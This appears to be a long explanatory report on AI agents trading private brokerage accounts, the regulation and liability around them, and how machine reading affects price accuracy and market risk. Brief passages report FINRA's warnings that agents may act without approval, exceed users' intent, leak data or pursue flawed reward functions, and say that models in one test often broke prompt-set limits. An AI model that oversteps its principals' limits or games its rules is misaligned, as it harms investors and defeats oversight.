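Large firms use language models widely, but mostly to help people. Business Standard reported in May 2026 that quantitative funds use them to read news and hedge funds use them to draft memos, but that firms trading real money still usually kept a "human in the loop". It named JPMorgan Chase and the hedge fund Balyasny among the firms that had adopted the technology for other work. In *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the trading firm Optiver describes giving language models its intern exam and a mock assessment for traders with six months' experience. Optiver found that recent models could price simple scenarios and outline basic strategies, but an intern with those skills would still not be allowed to trade the firm's money alone.

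Intelligent Alpha goes further and runs a fund driven by language models. The 68 percent figure comes from its earnings benchmark, not from the fund's returns. To judge the fund, an investor would need several years of returns after fees, independently audited and compared with an index of similar shares. Contest results are no substitute, even if every trade is public, because they cover a few weeks and the organisers often have something to sell. Azhang may be right that a language model can't make money without a sophisticated harness, but he has a commercial reason to say so, because Nof1's main business is a system that lets private investors build trading agents.

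The public contests could also understate how well language models can trade when professionals use them. Jim Moran, who writes the financial blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of the contests and found that the median model made money in only two. He expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund, which has private research and cheaper, faster execution.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, adds in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that many practical trading techniques have never been published, so a model can't learn them from public text. He knows of no trading bot with a lasting advantage, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep it secret. That is plausible, because a published strategy attracts competitors. If he is right, the lack of public success stories is only weak evidence that trading bots fail, and a firm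 that advertises its success needs to explain why it isn't keeping it secret.

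## Who is responsible when an agent trades a private investor's account?

Professional firms mostly don't let a language model trade without a person involved. Since the spring of 2026, however, several brokers have let private investors in the United States connect an AI agent to their accounts and have it place orders on its own. Under the terms of Robinhood, whose service is best documented, the customer bears the loss if the agent makes a bad trade. The law is less clear about whether the broker or the AI company owes the customer anything.

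### What the brokers offer

Robinhood started its Agentic Trading service on 27 May 2026. A customer opens a separate account, moves money into it and connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to other services. She then gives the agent instructions in plain words. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes one example that tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2 percent or more in a day.

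The agent trades by calling tools on Robinhood's system. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, which describes an early version, lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, another that places the order and a third that cancels it. The warnings go to the agent, so the customer may not see them unless the agent passes them on. At first, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they had bought. They can now trade options and cryptocurrencies too, according to the comparison website Finder.

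An agent can trade only in the separate account, but it can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, holdings and past orders. The separation limits how much money the agent can lose but does little to protect the customer's privacy. Once the data reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

Other brokers chose different designs. The table draws on a Finder article that WSOC-TV republished and, for Moomoo, on a *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times. The last column uses the four levels of oversight described earlier: approval of each order, live monitoring, limits and review, and unattended trading.

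| Broker and start in 2026 | Main safeguards | Level of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 31 March | The customer approves an agent before it starts, and everything stays inside one secure system | Limits and review |
| Moomoo, April | The article gives no details | Unclear |
| Robinhood, 27 May | Separate account, optional approval of each trade, a notification for every trade, disconnection at any time | Any of the four |
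| Coinbase, 11 June (mainly cryptocurrencies) | The customer sets strict limits on trade size and spending | Limits and review |
| SoFi, late June | The customer sets the rules and can backtest them before activation | Limits and review |

Approval means different things at Public and Robinhood. A Public customer approves the agent once, much as a fund manager might approve a model and then let it run. A Robinhood customer can review each order before the agent sends it, or tell the agent to trade without asking. Finder reports that approvals are on by default for what seems to be a newer Robinhood feature, in which agents work continuously or on a schedule.

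The level of oversight at Robinhood therefore depends on the customer. If she reviews every order, she is at the approval level. If she waives approval but follows the notifications as they arrive, she is monitoring live. If she only looks through the trades in the evening, she has limits and review, with her deposit as the main limit. If she forgets about the agent, the account is unattended. Nobody checks whether a Robinhood customer reads her notifications, whereas an EU investment firm must have staff who monitor its algorithms in real time.

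The investor can disconnect the agent with a single tap, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. Disconnecting it, like using a firm's kill switch, does not reverse trades, and she may have to cancel any open orders herself.

### Who pays for a bad trade

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into her agent's account and writes, "Buy $500 of Brackwell every time the price falls 2 percent in a day." On the morning of the headline, the price drops from $41 to $36. The agent might take the instruction to mean one purchase a day and buy $500 of shares at about $40.18. Or it might buy again after every further fall of 2 percent, making six purchases for a total of $3,000. By noon she is down $52 in the first case and $171 in the second.

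If the agent buys six times, all three parties have contributed to the loss. The customer wrote an ambiguous instruction, the AI company's model acted on the more expensive reading, and the broker carried out six orders for a falling share. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the whole loss. Every investment decision counts as hers, even when the agent trades without her confirmation, and Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from agents' decisions. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

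She could still complain to Robinhood, whose support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. The company expects this to help resolve disputes. The comparison would be useful if the agent had sold Brackwell after she told it to buy, but here it would only confirm that her instruction had two meanings. Robinhood's terms would not oblige it to pay even for a clear error by the agent.

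Contract terms can't cancel the duties that securities law places on a broker. So the investor's chances of recovering any losses depend on which of those duties apply when an outside agent makes the decisions.

### Why firms' duties may not reach her agent

Regulation Best Interest requires US brokers to act in a private customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. Robinhood describes the agent's account as self-directed and says it does not recommend the agents. If Robinhood makes no recommendation, the rule may not apply. The agent may well have recommended Brackwell, but it is not a broker, and AI companies have so far operated largely outside securities regulation.

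The market access rule applies because it covers every order that passes through a broker, whether a person or a program sent it. But six purchases of $500 in an actively traded share would probably pass all its checks.

The EU and UK rules have a similar gap. Investment firms must test and monitor their trading algorithms and keep a kill switch, but a private person who connects Claude to her own savings is not an investment firm. Her broker is one, but it may not count as trading algorithmically when it only passes on her agent's orders, because the definition of algorithmic trading excludes systems that only route orders. A program could then choose the share, price and quantity without any firm having to test the program first.

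SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 that, as a general principle, firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). This settles who is responsible if a broker builds its own agent. The principle is much less helpful for Robinhood's design, as *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 2026 post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, points out. Robinhood provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects the two, so any of them could be the one who "deployed" the agent.

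### Warnings and questions in the United States

FINRA named AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 oversight report. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarises the report's warnings. Agents could act without a person's approval, go beyond what the user intended, leak sensitive data or make decisions that are hard to follow. General-purpose agents often lack the knowledge for complex financial tasks. A badly designed reward function, the score that a model learns to maximise, could also push agents towards decisions that harm investors or markets.

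FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where human oversight is necessary. Robinhood's order history and notifications partly provide that tracking, but Robinhood leaves much of the decision about where oversight is necessary to its customers, who may never have thought about it. FINRA has also asked brokers how they use agents. In October 2026 its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. His statement doesn't settle what those obligations require when the agent belongs to the customer.

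Members of Congress put this question to the SEC. In a letter dated 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent Atkins 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. (The letter has seven names on it, but the press release, Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), adds an eighth, Brittany Pettersen.) They mainly wanted to know:

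- whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies, or formally approved anything, before agentic trading began
- whether it requires or recommends safeguards, such as limits on funding, positions and order sizes, approval of trades, or transaction logs
- whether a broker keeps all its usual duties when a customer uses an outside agent
- when an agent's developer must register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether the agent must act in the user's best interest
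- whether the SEC has studied agents that act on false or manipulated information, or that all trade alike
- whether the SEC's present powers are sufficient or Congress needs to act

The third and fourth questions matter most for the customer who lost $171. If the broker keeps all its duties, she could argue that it should have stopped or questioned the repeated purchases. If the developer counts as an adviser, she could argue that the agent gave her bad advice. Without an answer to either question, she can rely only on the broker's terms.

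The elmerdata.ai post reports finding no public reply by 13 August. There seems to have been no reply or new SEC rule on such agents since. This suggests that the SEC is in no hurry, though the silence may not mean much, because the letter came from members of the minority party, and an agency can answer such a letter privately or not at all. In February, a senator asked Atkins whether banks and brokers had proper safeguards for AI agents. Atkins shared the concern but replied that "people are still experimenting", as FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing* reports. Within five months, all the brokers in the table had put their products on sale.

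### What European regulators have done

The UK regulator, the FCA, has given more guidance but no new rules. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. It may need authorisation if its agent does regulated work, such as giving financial advice. An authorised firm stays responsible for the AI systems it uses, whether it built or bought them.

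The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. A firm should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Under a design like Robinhood's, the broker knows which orders come from an agent because they all arrive through a separate account. It may not know what the customer told the agent to do unless it keeps the instructions.

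The guidance came out in the same week that Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, in the UK. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the UK version, unlike the American one, cannot see users' bank balances or investment holdings. Meta plans to connect it to UK banks after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. The FCA told consumers to check what protections they have, "if any", when they use AI agents.

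Some advice from AI would remain unprotected even if every company followed the guidance. In October, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that tools offering general information rather than a recommendation for a particular person are not regulated. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that he thought this boundary might eventually have to change but was not asking for new powers yet. An AI company might therefore need authorisation if its agent tells a particular customer to buy Brackwell, but not if the agent only explains Brackwell's filing, even though a general-purpose model can do both in the same conversation.

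In the EU, regulators have mainly issued warnings. Sweden's financial regulator and ESMA warned in March 2025 against taking investment advice from AI, according to the Swedish business news site Realtid. Public AI tools have no duty to act in the user's best interest, and no regulator supervises them, even if their advice looks personal. The Swedish regulator is not responsible for supervising agents that people build for themselves.

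Realtid contrasts these agents with Avanza Sigma, a Swedish service in which an algorithm chooses individual shares for the customer. The company behind it is licensed and must assess whether the service suits the customer, handle complaints and answer for how it manages the money. The minimum investment is one million kronor, on which customers pay 0.55 to 0.85 percent a year, or 5,500 to 8,500 kronor. That minimum excludes most private investors, including those who might be most tempted to build their own agent.

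### How many people use agents, and with what results

Neil McDonald, Moomoo's chief executive in the United States, estimated that agents could carry out about 20 percent of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026. The forecast concerns Moomoo's own product, so the company has a commercial interest in making agents look popular. Even if the forecast proves right, the share of customers who use agents might be much smaller than 20 percent. If 2 percent of customers used agents, and each traded 12 times as much as the average customer without one, agents would account for about 20 percent of the volume.

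Robinhood's figures are smaller. The Information reports that its 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, or about one account for every 400 customers. Most of the customers using them were experimenting, and some seemed to use their agents more for research than for trading. Finder later put the number at about 200,000 accounts, with more than $1.6 billion of trading. That averages roughly $8,000 of trading per account, which a customer could reach by buying $4,000 of shares and selling them again.

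Interest could grow. Research for the FCA suggests that about a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026). But people often say they would use something and then don't, especially when their savings are involved.

Reliable evidence on customers' results is scarce. The *Wall Street Journal* interviewed Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old whose agent looks for large options trades and copies the most promising ones. He said his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months and one trade had returned over 500 percent. Another investor, Colin Edsman, said his Claude agents were beating most of the accounts he runs himself. Neither reported a major loss. Such stories can't show how the average customer does, because people with good results are more willing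 to talk about them, and a single lucky options trade can account for much of a gain.

The same article describes a more systematic study, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which researchers asked AI models to design a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios of highly valued companies that the media often cover, and did not appear to outperform passive benchmarks.

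A single mistake does more damage when an account holds only a few companies. If an agent divides $5,000 equally among five companies and one of them is Brackwell, the fall from $41 to $36 costs the customer about $122. If she holds a fund that divides the money equally among 500 companies, it costs her about $1.22. The extra risk could be worthwhile if the models chose better companies than a fund does, but neither this research nor Wang's test of six models found that they do.

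### Wider access or stricter limits?

Professionals have long had software that watches the market and trades for them, but most private investors could not write the code. Now private investors can describe a rule in a sentence, and an agent can carry it out while they are at work or asleep. Angel Gutierrez, an options trader who uses an agent to decide when to sell, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agent is like a version of himself with no emotions. Atkins also sees wider access to sophisticated tools as one of the benefits of AI, and Foster and Sherman accept that agents could help investors make faster and better-informed decisions.

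Private investors are free to make terrible trades by hand, such as putting all their savings into one share, so it may seem odd to forbid them from telling a program to do the same. This argument works best when the agent follows a plan that its owner understands. Wang found that a model could reliably keep more cash in dangerous markets when told to, which many people find hard to do themselves.

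McDonald calls the customers who use agents "mini hedge funds", but a hedge fund has people who manage risk and can overrule a trader, while a private investor usually has no one else to do this. Robinhood warns customers that strategies run by AI can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Financial firms are more cautious with their own agents. In a Bank of England and FCA survey from October 2026, 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

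A stricter rule would require customers to approve every trade. That would have stopped the six purchases of Brackwell if the customer had checked them properly. But it would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and a customer who receives many requests may click past them, as Citigroup's trader did with the warnings.

Limits in the broker's own software seem more promising. A broker could cap the size of an order, the number of trades a day and the share of the account in any one company, as Coinbase already does for trade size and spending. Instructions in the prompt are less reliable, since models in Zhao and colleagues' test often broke such limits. Software limits would not make an agent better at choosing shares, and they would annoy a customer who wanted to buy six times in a morning. But a default of one purchase per company per day, which she could change only before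 the market opened, would have kept her loss on Brackwell to $52.

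## Would prices become more accurate if machines understood more?

The investor's agent paid up to $40.18 for Brackwell shares because the market took a morning to react to a sentence the company had already published. If enough machines had understood the note on page 87 when the filing came out, the price would have dropped to about $36 almost at once, and the agent would have bought at that price.

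Better machine reading would probably make prices reflect published facts sooner. It is less clear that prices would reflect more unpublished facts, because someone has to look for those and expect to profit from finding them.

### Companies that few people read about

A share price is accurate if it is close to what the share would be worth to someone who knew all the relevant facts. The simplest argument that machines would help is that they read faster than people. A typical annual report has about 20,000 words, which takes 100 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. At that speed, one person would need more than three working years to read the reports of 4,000 companies. A language model could read them overnight, although it would misread some.

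Dozens of analysts may follow a large company, so a machine that also reads its filings would add little. A small company may have no analysts at all, and an important detail on page 87 of its filing could go unread for weeks. This fits Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that prices reacted more slowly to headlines about small companies.

Many pricing errors also remain. Besides the slow reactions to bad news and figures, Didisheim and colleagues found that investors overreacted to ambiguous news and to topics that attracted a lot of attention. A machine that only traded faster in the direction of the first reaction would make these overreactions worse.

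### Why prices can't contain everything

Grossman and Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why making filings cheaper to read can't make prices perfectly accurate as long as reading them still costs something. If the price of every share already reflected every filing, a fund that paid to read filings would gain nothing from them and would stop. But if every fund stopped, prices would no longer reflect the filings, and reading them would be profitable again. The market therefore settles in between, with just enough mispricing left to cover the readers' costs.

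Suppose the funds that read filings earn a total of $100 million a year from mispricing and share it equally. If reading costs each fund $5 million a year, 20 funds can cover their costs. If the cost falls to $500,000, 200 funds can, each earning a tenth as much as before. In both cases the funds together spend $100 million a year on reading.

In practice the $100 million would shrink as funds compete for it. Each fund that sells Brackwell because of page 87 pushes the price towards $36 and leaves less profit for the next fund. If the total falls to $30 million, only 60 funds can cover a cost of half a million each, and prices are more accurate because less mispricing remains. Cheaper reading also makes it worthwhile for funds to read about companies they used to ignore. If mispricing in a group of tiny companies yields $1 million a year, no fund will spend $5 million reading about them,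 but two funds could spend half a million each.

Grossman and Stiglitz worked this out for a share whose payoff has two parts. Traders can learn one part by paying a cost *c*, and nobody can learn the other part in advance. Traders who don't pay can still learn something from the price, because the informed traders' buying pushes it up. They can't learn everything, because random changes in the supply of shares also move the price. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in the learnable part that the price reveals is

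ρ² = 1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) ÷ n

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the other part. If the two parts vary equally (*n* = 1) and 2*ac* = 0.2, the price reveals 78 percent of what traders could learn. If the cost falls to a tenth of that level, the price reveals 98 percent.

The amount of random trading does not appear in the formula because it has two effects that cancel exactly in this model. More random trading hides the informed traders better, but this also attracts more of them.

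In the model, very cheap information also reduces trading. If nearly everyone is informed, prices are accurate, but nearly everyone agrees on what the share is worth and so has little reason to trade. Real markets would keep some trading, since a pension fund has to sell shares to pay pensions whatever it thinks Brackwell is worth.

### Faster reactions and new facts

In the model, a trader can buy the information at a known price. That describes page 87 quite well, since anyone can download the filing, but it poorly describes the discovery that Brackwell's customer is hiring pump engineers, because nobody knows in advance that there is anything to discover. A market could become much faster at using information in filings while getting worse at finding information that nobody knew to look for.

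Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, measured the fast reactions. Nasdaq gave them records of trades in 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009, marked to show whether any of 26 HFT firms was on either side. For each second, they estimated two components of a stock's price:

observed price = lasting value + temporary error

One example of a temporary error is the dip in price when a fund sells a large number of shares quickly. On balance, the HFT firms traded in the same direction as the lasting value was moving and against the temporary errors. In large stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a rise of 0.21 basis points in the lasting value. The pattern also held on the days when lasting values were most volatile.

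HFT therefore seems to have made prices more accurate, but only by moving them slightly earlier. The firms' trades predicted price changes no more than three or four seconds ahead. The firms also concentrated on large stocks, whose prices were already the most accurate. They accounted for about 42 percent of trading in large stocks and 18 percent in small ones, and earned over 200 times as much from the large ones. The researchers could not observe how other traders would have behaved without HFT firms, so the study can't show whether prices would have been less accurate.

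A later study, presented at Imperial College London, credits HFT firms with 60 to 80 percent of price discovery, the process by which information gets into prices. Most of that came from their limit orders. For example, a market maker that lowers its bid for Brackwell from $40.99 to $39 after bad news moves the price without trading.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) measures, over weeks instead of seconds, how much of the information in a company's scheduled report was in the share price before the report came out. The more the price moves beforehand, compared with its jump on the day, the more of the news investors had worked out for themselves.

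Weller's data covered 54,879 stock-quarters (one stock in one quarter). When algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, prices contained 9 to 13 percent less information, and the difference appeared up to a month before the report. Suppose investors who noticed the customer's job adverts had sold enough Brackwell shares to take the price from $41 to $39 before the filing, so that $2 of the eventual $5 fall came early. A reduction of 9 to 13 percent would shrink that early fall to between $1.74 and $1.82.

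The likely reason is that an investor who has discovered something must trade to profit from it, and fast programs can respond to her orders. If they lower their bids after her first few sales, she sells the rest at worse prices and earns less from her research. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that fewer people will then do research. Weller and Brogaard's team can both be right, because programs that quickly spread existing information through the market can also make it less profitable to gather new information.

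This may also affect how companies invest. In a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Yan (2019) found that algorithmic trading made companies' investment less sensitive to their share prices, and that companies performed worse after periods of heavy algorithmic trading. Managers can learn from a share price because it combines what many outsiders know. If fewer outsiders study the pump industry, a fall in Brackwell's share price gives its directors less reason to reconsider a new factory.

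### When a quick answer makes a good one unprofitable

Cheap information can also discourage research directly. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) presents a theoretical model in which investors can trade on a rough signal now or on a precise one later, after filtering out errors. When rough signals become cheaper, prices reflect them earlier, which leaves less profit for anyone who waits for the precise one.

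Suppose a share of Brackwell is equally likely to be worth $41 or $36, depending on how profitable the lost contract was. With no further information, the price is $38.50. An analyst can find out which value is right in two weeks, at a cost of $2 for each share she can trade before her own orders move the price.

Now suppose a program can read the filing immediately and guess which value is right. If its guesses are right 80 percent of the time and the market trades on them, the price moves to $40 or $37. The analyst then gains only $1 a share when the program is right and $4 when it is wrong, for an average of $1.60.

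| Quick guess | Average error in the price on the first day, which is also the analyst's gain per share before costs | Does her research pay? | Average error after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.50 | Yes | About zero |
| Right 60 percent of the time | $2.40 | Yes | About zero |
| Right 80 percent of the time | $1.60 | No | $1.60 |

The better program makes the price more accurate on the first day but less accurate two weeks later, because nobody finds out the truth. In a 2017 draft, Dugast and Foucault described the same pattern, in which cheaper rough signals make prices more informative in the short run but not necessarily in the long run. The middle row shows an exception they noted in an earlier version, where very unreliable raw information does not reduce the value of careful research.

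A program that was always right would make the analyst unnecessary, and the price would be accurate from the start. The harm in this example comes from machines good enough to remove most of the profit but still prone to mistakes that only slower research would catch. Many language models probably fit that description today. But this is a theory, and the size of the effect depends on what research costs and how much the quick guess leaves out.

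### Would a machine researcher escape the problem?

A language model that connects the job adverts with Brackwell is doing the kind of research that Weller found to be in decline. It still has to sell shares, and fast programs can respond to its orders as easily as to a person's, so it faces the problem that caused the decline. But its research may cost much less than a person's.

Suppose a fund spends $5 million on a year of research into pump makers and earns $6 million in trading profits from it. If fast programs take $1.5 million of those profits, the research loses money and the fund gives it up. If a machine can do the same research for $500,000, the fund still makes $4 million. Machine research could therefore grow even though each discovery earns less.

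That calculation assumes only one fund has the machine. If 50 funds run similar models on the same adverts, they will tend to make the same discovery on the same evening and compete away the profit. The price would become more accurate, but a fund could no longer count on making money from the search. It would have a better chance if it had private information or asked a question that nobody else had asked.

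The result also depends on whether computing gets cheaper or data more plentiful. In another model, by Dugast and Foucault, investors test possible predictors of share values one after another until they find one that is good enough. Cheaper computing makes them more demanding, because another test costs less. More data can make them less demanding, because it increases both competition and the average number of failed tests before a success. Even so, the published version, *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025), concludes that more data makes prices more informative overall.

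*Speed Acquisition*, a theoretical paper, models investors who can pay for speed as well as information. In the model, better information technology can encourage investors to buy more speed, and prices can end up less accurate in the long run.

Easier searching also helps only if someone can tell real discoveries from coincidences. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, argues that this checking, rather than the ability to process information, may become the scarce resource. It also warns that when many models trade on the same false signal, their trades can make it look correct for a while.

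Machine research could reverse Weller's result if it becomes cheap enough, but no study seems to have repeated his test yet for companies that machines research heavily.

### Companies that write for machines

Companies know that programs read their filings, and some change what they write. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, estimated how many machines read each company's filings, partly from how often programs downloaded them. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for programs to process and avoided words that trading programs were likely to count as negative.

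Loughran and McDonald's list of negative financial words, published in 2011, made it possible to test whether machines were the reason. Many programs adopted the new list, while other words appeared only on older lists meant for human readers. Companies with many machine readers cut back on the words from the new list in particular, whereas a general shift to a more cheerful tone would have reduced both kinds. Loughran and McDonald had made their list long partly to prevent companies from avoiding the words on it.

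Companies with many machine readers also changed how they spoke. Software that measures emotion in speech rated their managers as more positive and excited on recordings. In a summary of the published version, Cao adds that the researchers used BERT's arrival in 2018 as a second test. The adjustment was stronger at companies that needed to raise outside money, and at those less likely to be sued over it.

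Some of this makes prices more accurate. If Brackwell puts its sales by customer in a clean table, a program is less likely to misread them. Word choice can make prices less accurate, because a program that counts words misses bad news in dry wording like that on page 87. A model that understands the sentence is harder to mislead, because the company still has to disclose that 30 percent of its sales may disappear. But companies can also test their drafts on a language model and rewrite them until the model's assessment improves before publishing.

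### Evidence since ChatGPT

Researchers have used ChatGPT outages to estimate how its use affects the market. A team at Singapore Management University found that trading volume fell by about 10 percent of its average level during outages, which suggests that many investors were already using ChatGPT to decide on trades. The drop doesn't show that the trades were good, but the team also found that trading with generative AI made prices more informative in the long run.

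*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* uses outages to measure how quickly prices adjust. The measure is the variance ratio, which for ten-minute and one-minute returns would be

variance of ten-minute returns ÷ (10 × variance of one-minute returns)

The ratio is 1 if each minute's price movement is unrelated to the one before. It is higher if the price adjusts to news gradually, because one fall then tends to follow another. The ratio rose during outages, so prices apparently adjusted more slowly without ChatGPT.

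The same paper reports that stock prices became more efficient after ChatGPT's launch for companies more exposed to it, but that the gain peaked after about ten and a half months, in the autumn of 2023, and then shrank. The proposed explanation is that each new user adds information to the market but also tends to make the same mistakes as other users, and eventually the shared mistakes outweigh the information. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the peak may have moved, but a better model could still produce shared mistakes if everybody uses it.

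Where people use the models also seems to matter. Peng and co-authors compared AI-written posts on two websites for investors between 2022 and 2024. On Seeking Alpha, which edits what it publishes, the posts helped prices absorb information. On Reddit's r/WallStreetBets, an unmoderated forum, they encouraged trading unrelated to what companies were worth.

It is unclear which investors have gained most. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that did not, while other kinds of fund saw no significant gain. Another draft of that paper adds that hedge funds' use of AI made prices more efficient but at first widened the information gap between investors. The outage study of price adjustment, by contrast, found that private investors' trading improved relative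 to institutions'. Both results could be true if hedge funds and private investors gained at the expense of slower institutions.

### A gain for society or a transfer?

A trader who sells Brackwell at $41 just before the price falls to $36 gains $5 a share at the buyer's expense. Society gains only if the more accurate price leads someone to make a better decision, such as a bank declining to finance a factory that has lost its main customer. The bank could easily decide differently if it learned of the loss three weeks earlier, but not if it learned a thousandth of a second earlier.

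Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges reward being a thousandth of a second faster because they process orders one at a time. Suppose eleven equally fast programs receive the Brackwell headline at the same moment. One belongs to a market maker and tries to cancel its standing bid for 300 shares at $40.99, while the other ten try to sell to it. The cancellation arrives first only one time in eleven. Otherwise, one of the ten gains $1,497 by selling shares that are now worth $36, although all eleven programs had the same information.

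Any of the eleven can improve its chances by buying faster equipment, but if they all do, their chances go back to what they were. Budish and his co-authors found in exchange data that competition had raised the speed needed to profit from such opportunities without making them smaller or rarer.

They propose that exchanges instead hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. The market maker would then usually have time to cancel. If it did not, the ten sellers would have to compete on price, and an offer to sell at $36.50 would be filled before an offer to sell at $40.

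Language models could extend this race to documents, and funds could spend heavily to finish reading a long document a second before their rivals. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) shows in a model that as information gets cheaper, traders gather more of it than is good for society and trade on it too much. No policy based only on the share's price and each trader's own volume can correct both problems. A policy could correct both if the authorities could verify who had gathered information, or if a tax could depend on the total volume traded.

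Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether more informative prices benefit society, but the answer could depend on whether funds' total gains from mispricing shrink. In the earlier example, those gains are $100 million a year, which the funds take from other investors and spend entirely on reading. If cheaper reading shrinks the total to $30 million, the funds still only break even, but other investors keep $70 million that would otherwise have paid for analysts and computers. A person who owns an index fund and never reads a filing would share in that gain. In a pure speed race, the total stays at $100 million and the funds spend it on faster machines.

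## What new risks come with machines that act on text?

False statements can mislead a trading program that reads text. They can affect a program that follows only prices indirectly, through the trades of others who believe them. A fund racing to read a document a second before its rivals has little time to check whether it is true. Language models bring further risks, because many funds may rely on the same few models and because an agent that understands a rule may also find a way around it.

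### Two false headlines

On 23 April 2013, someone broke into the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. New York time, according to KQED. The main US share indexes fell about 1 percent within minutes, and Reuters estimated that the companies in the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in market value. Oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also dropped. The Associated Press (2013) denied the report at 1:12. The Dow had recovered its losses by 1:18, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*.

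The speed of the fall is weak evidence that machines caused it, although it led many people to blame them. *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015) describes research at the University at Buffalo that attributed the fall to algorithms on that basis. But *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, a post on Eric Brown's personal blog, dates the start of the selling to about two minutes after the tweet. If he is right, people had plenty of time to read 12 words and sell. Even a fall within seconds wouldn't prove that programs were reading tweets, because once a few people had sold, market makers' programs would have lowered their bids without reading anything.

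The false report of 7 April 2025 moved prices much further. It came just after the two-day fall over the new US tariffs, when investors were desperate for any sign of relief. The times below come from PolitiFact, an NBC News article linked by Axios, and Michigan Public (2025).

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 a.m. | A Fox News presenter asks Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs |
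| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | The first posts on X exaggerate Hassett's answer and claim that a pause is under consideration |
| About 10:14 | CNBC mentions the claim on air while trying to explain the rise |
| 10:18 | US shares have swung by $2.4 trillion in the ten minutes since 10:08 |

Reuters then published the claim that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause, citing CNBC, and the White House denied it. The S&P 500 had risen by more than 7 percent and lost nearly all of that gain, according to *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025).

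Accounts differ on who did the buying. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, the *Wall Street Journal* blamed misleading headlines that set off high-frequency trading, and said the whole episode lasted just over 30 minutes. Market Index wrote in *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* (2025) that funds and other institutions had probably driven the rise while liquidity was thin. Both could be right, since institutions trade through algorithms. No regulator seems to have published trading records that would settle the question. Prices also began to rise two minutes before the first X posts, so some buyers either had an earlier source or were buying for another reason. 404 Media reported in *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs* that the news service Benzinga also carried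 the false headline and blamed X for it.

A simple safeguard, such as waiting for a second news organisation to confirm the story, would have failed in 2025. A program with that rule would have counted CNBC and Reuters as two sources, although Reuters was citing CNBC and CNBC was partly reacting to the price. Checking whether the claim was plausible would also have failed, because two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries. A language model could have done better by tracing the claim to the Fox interview and finding that Hassett had not said it.

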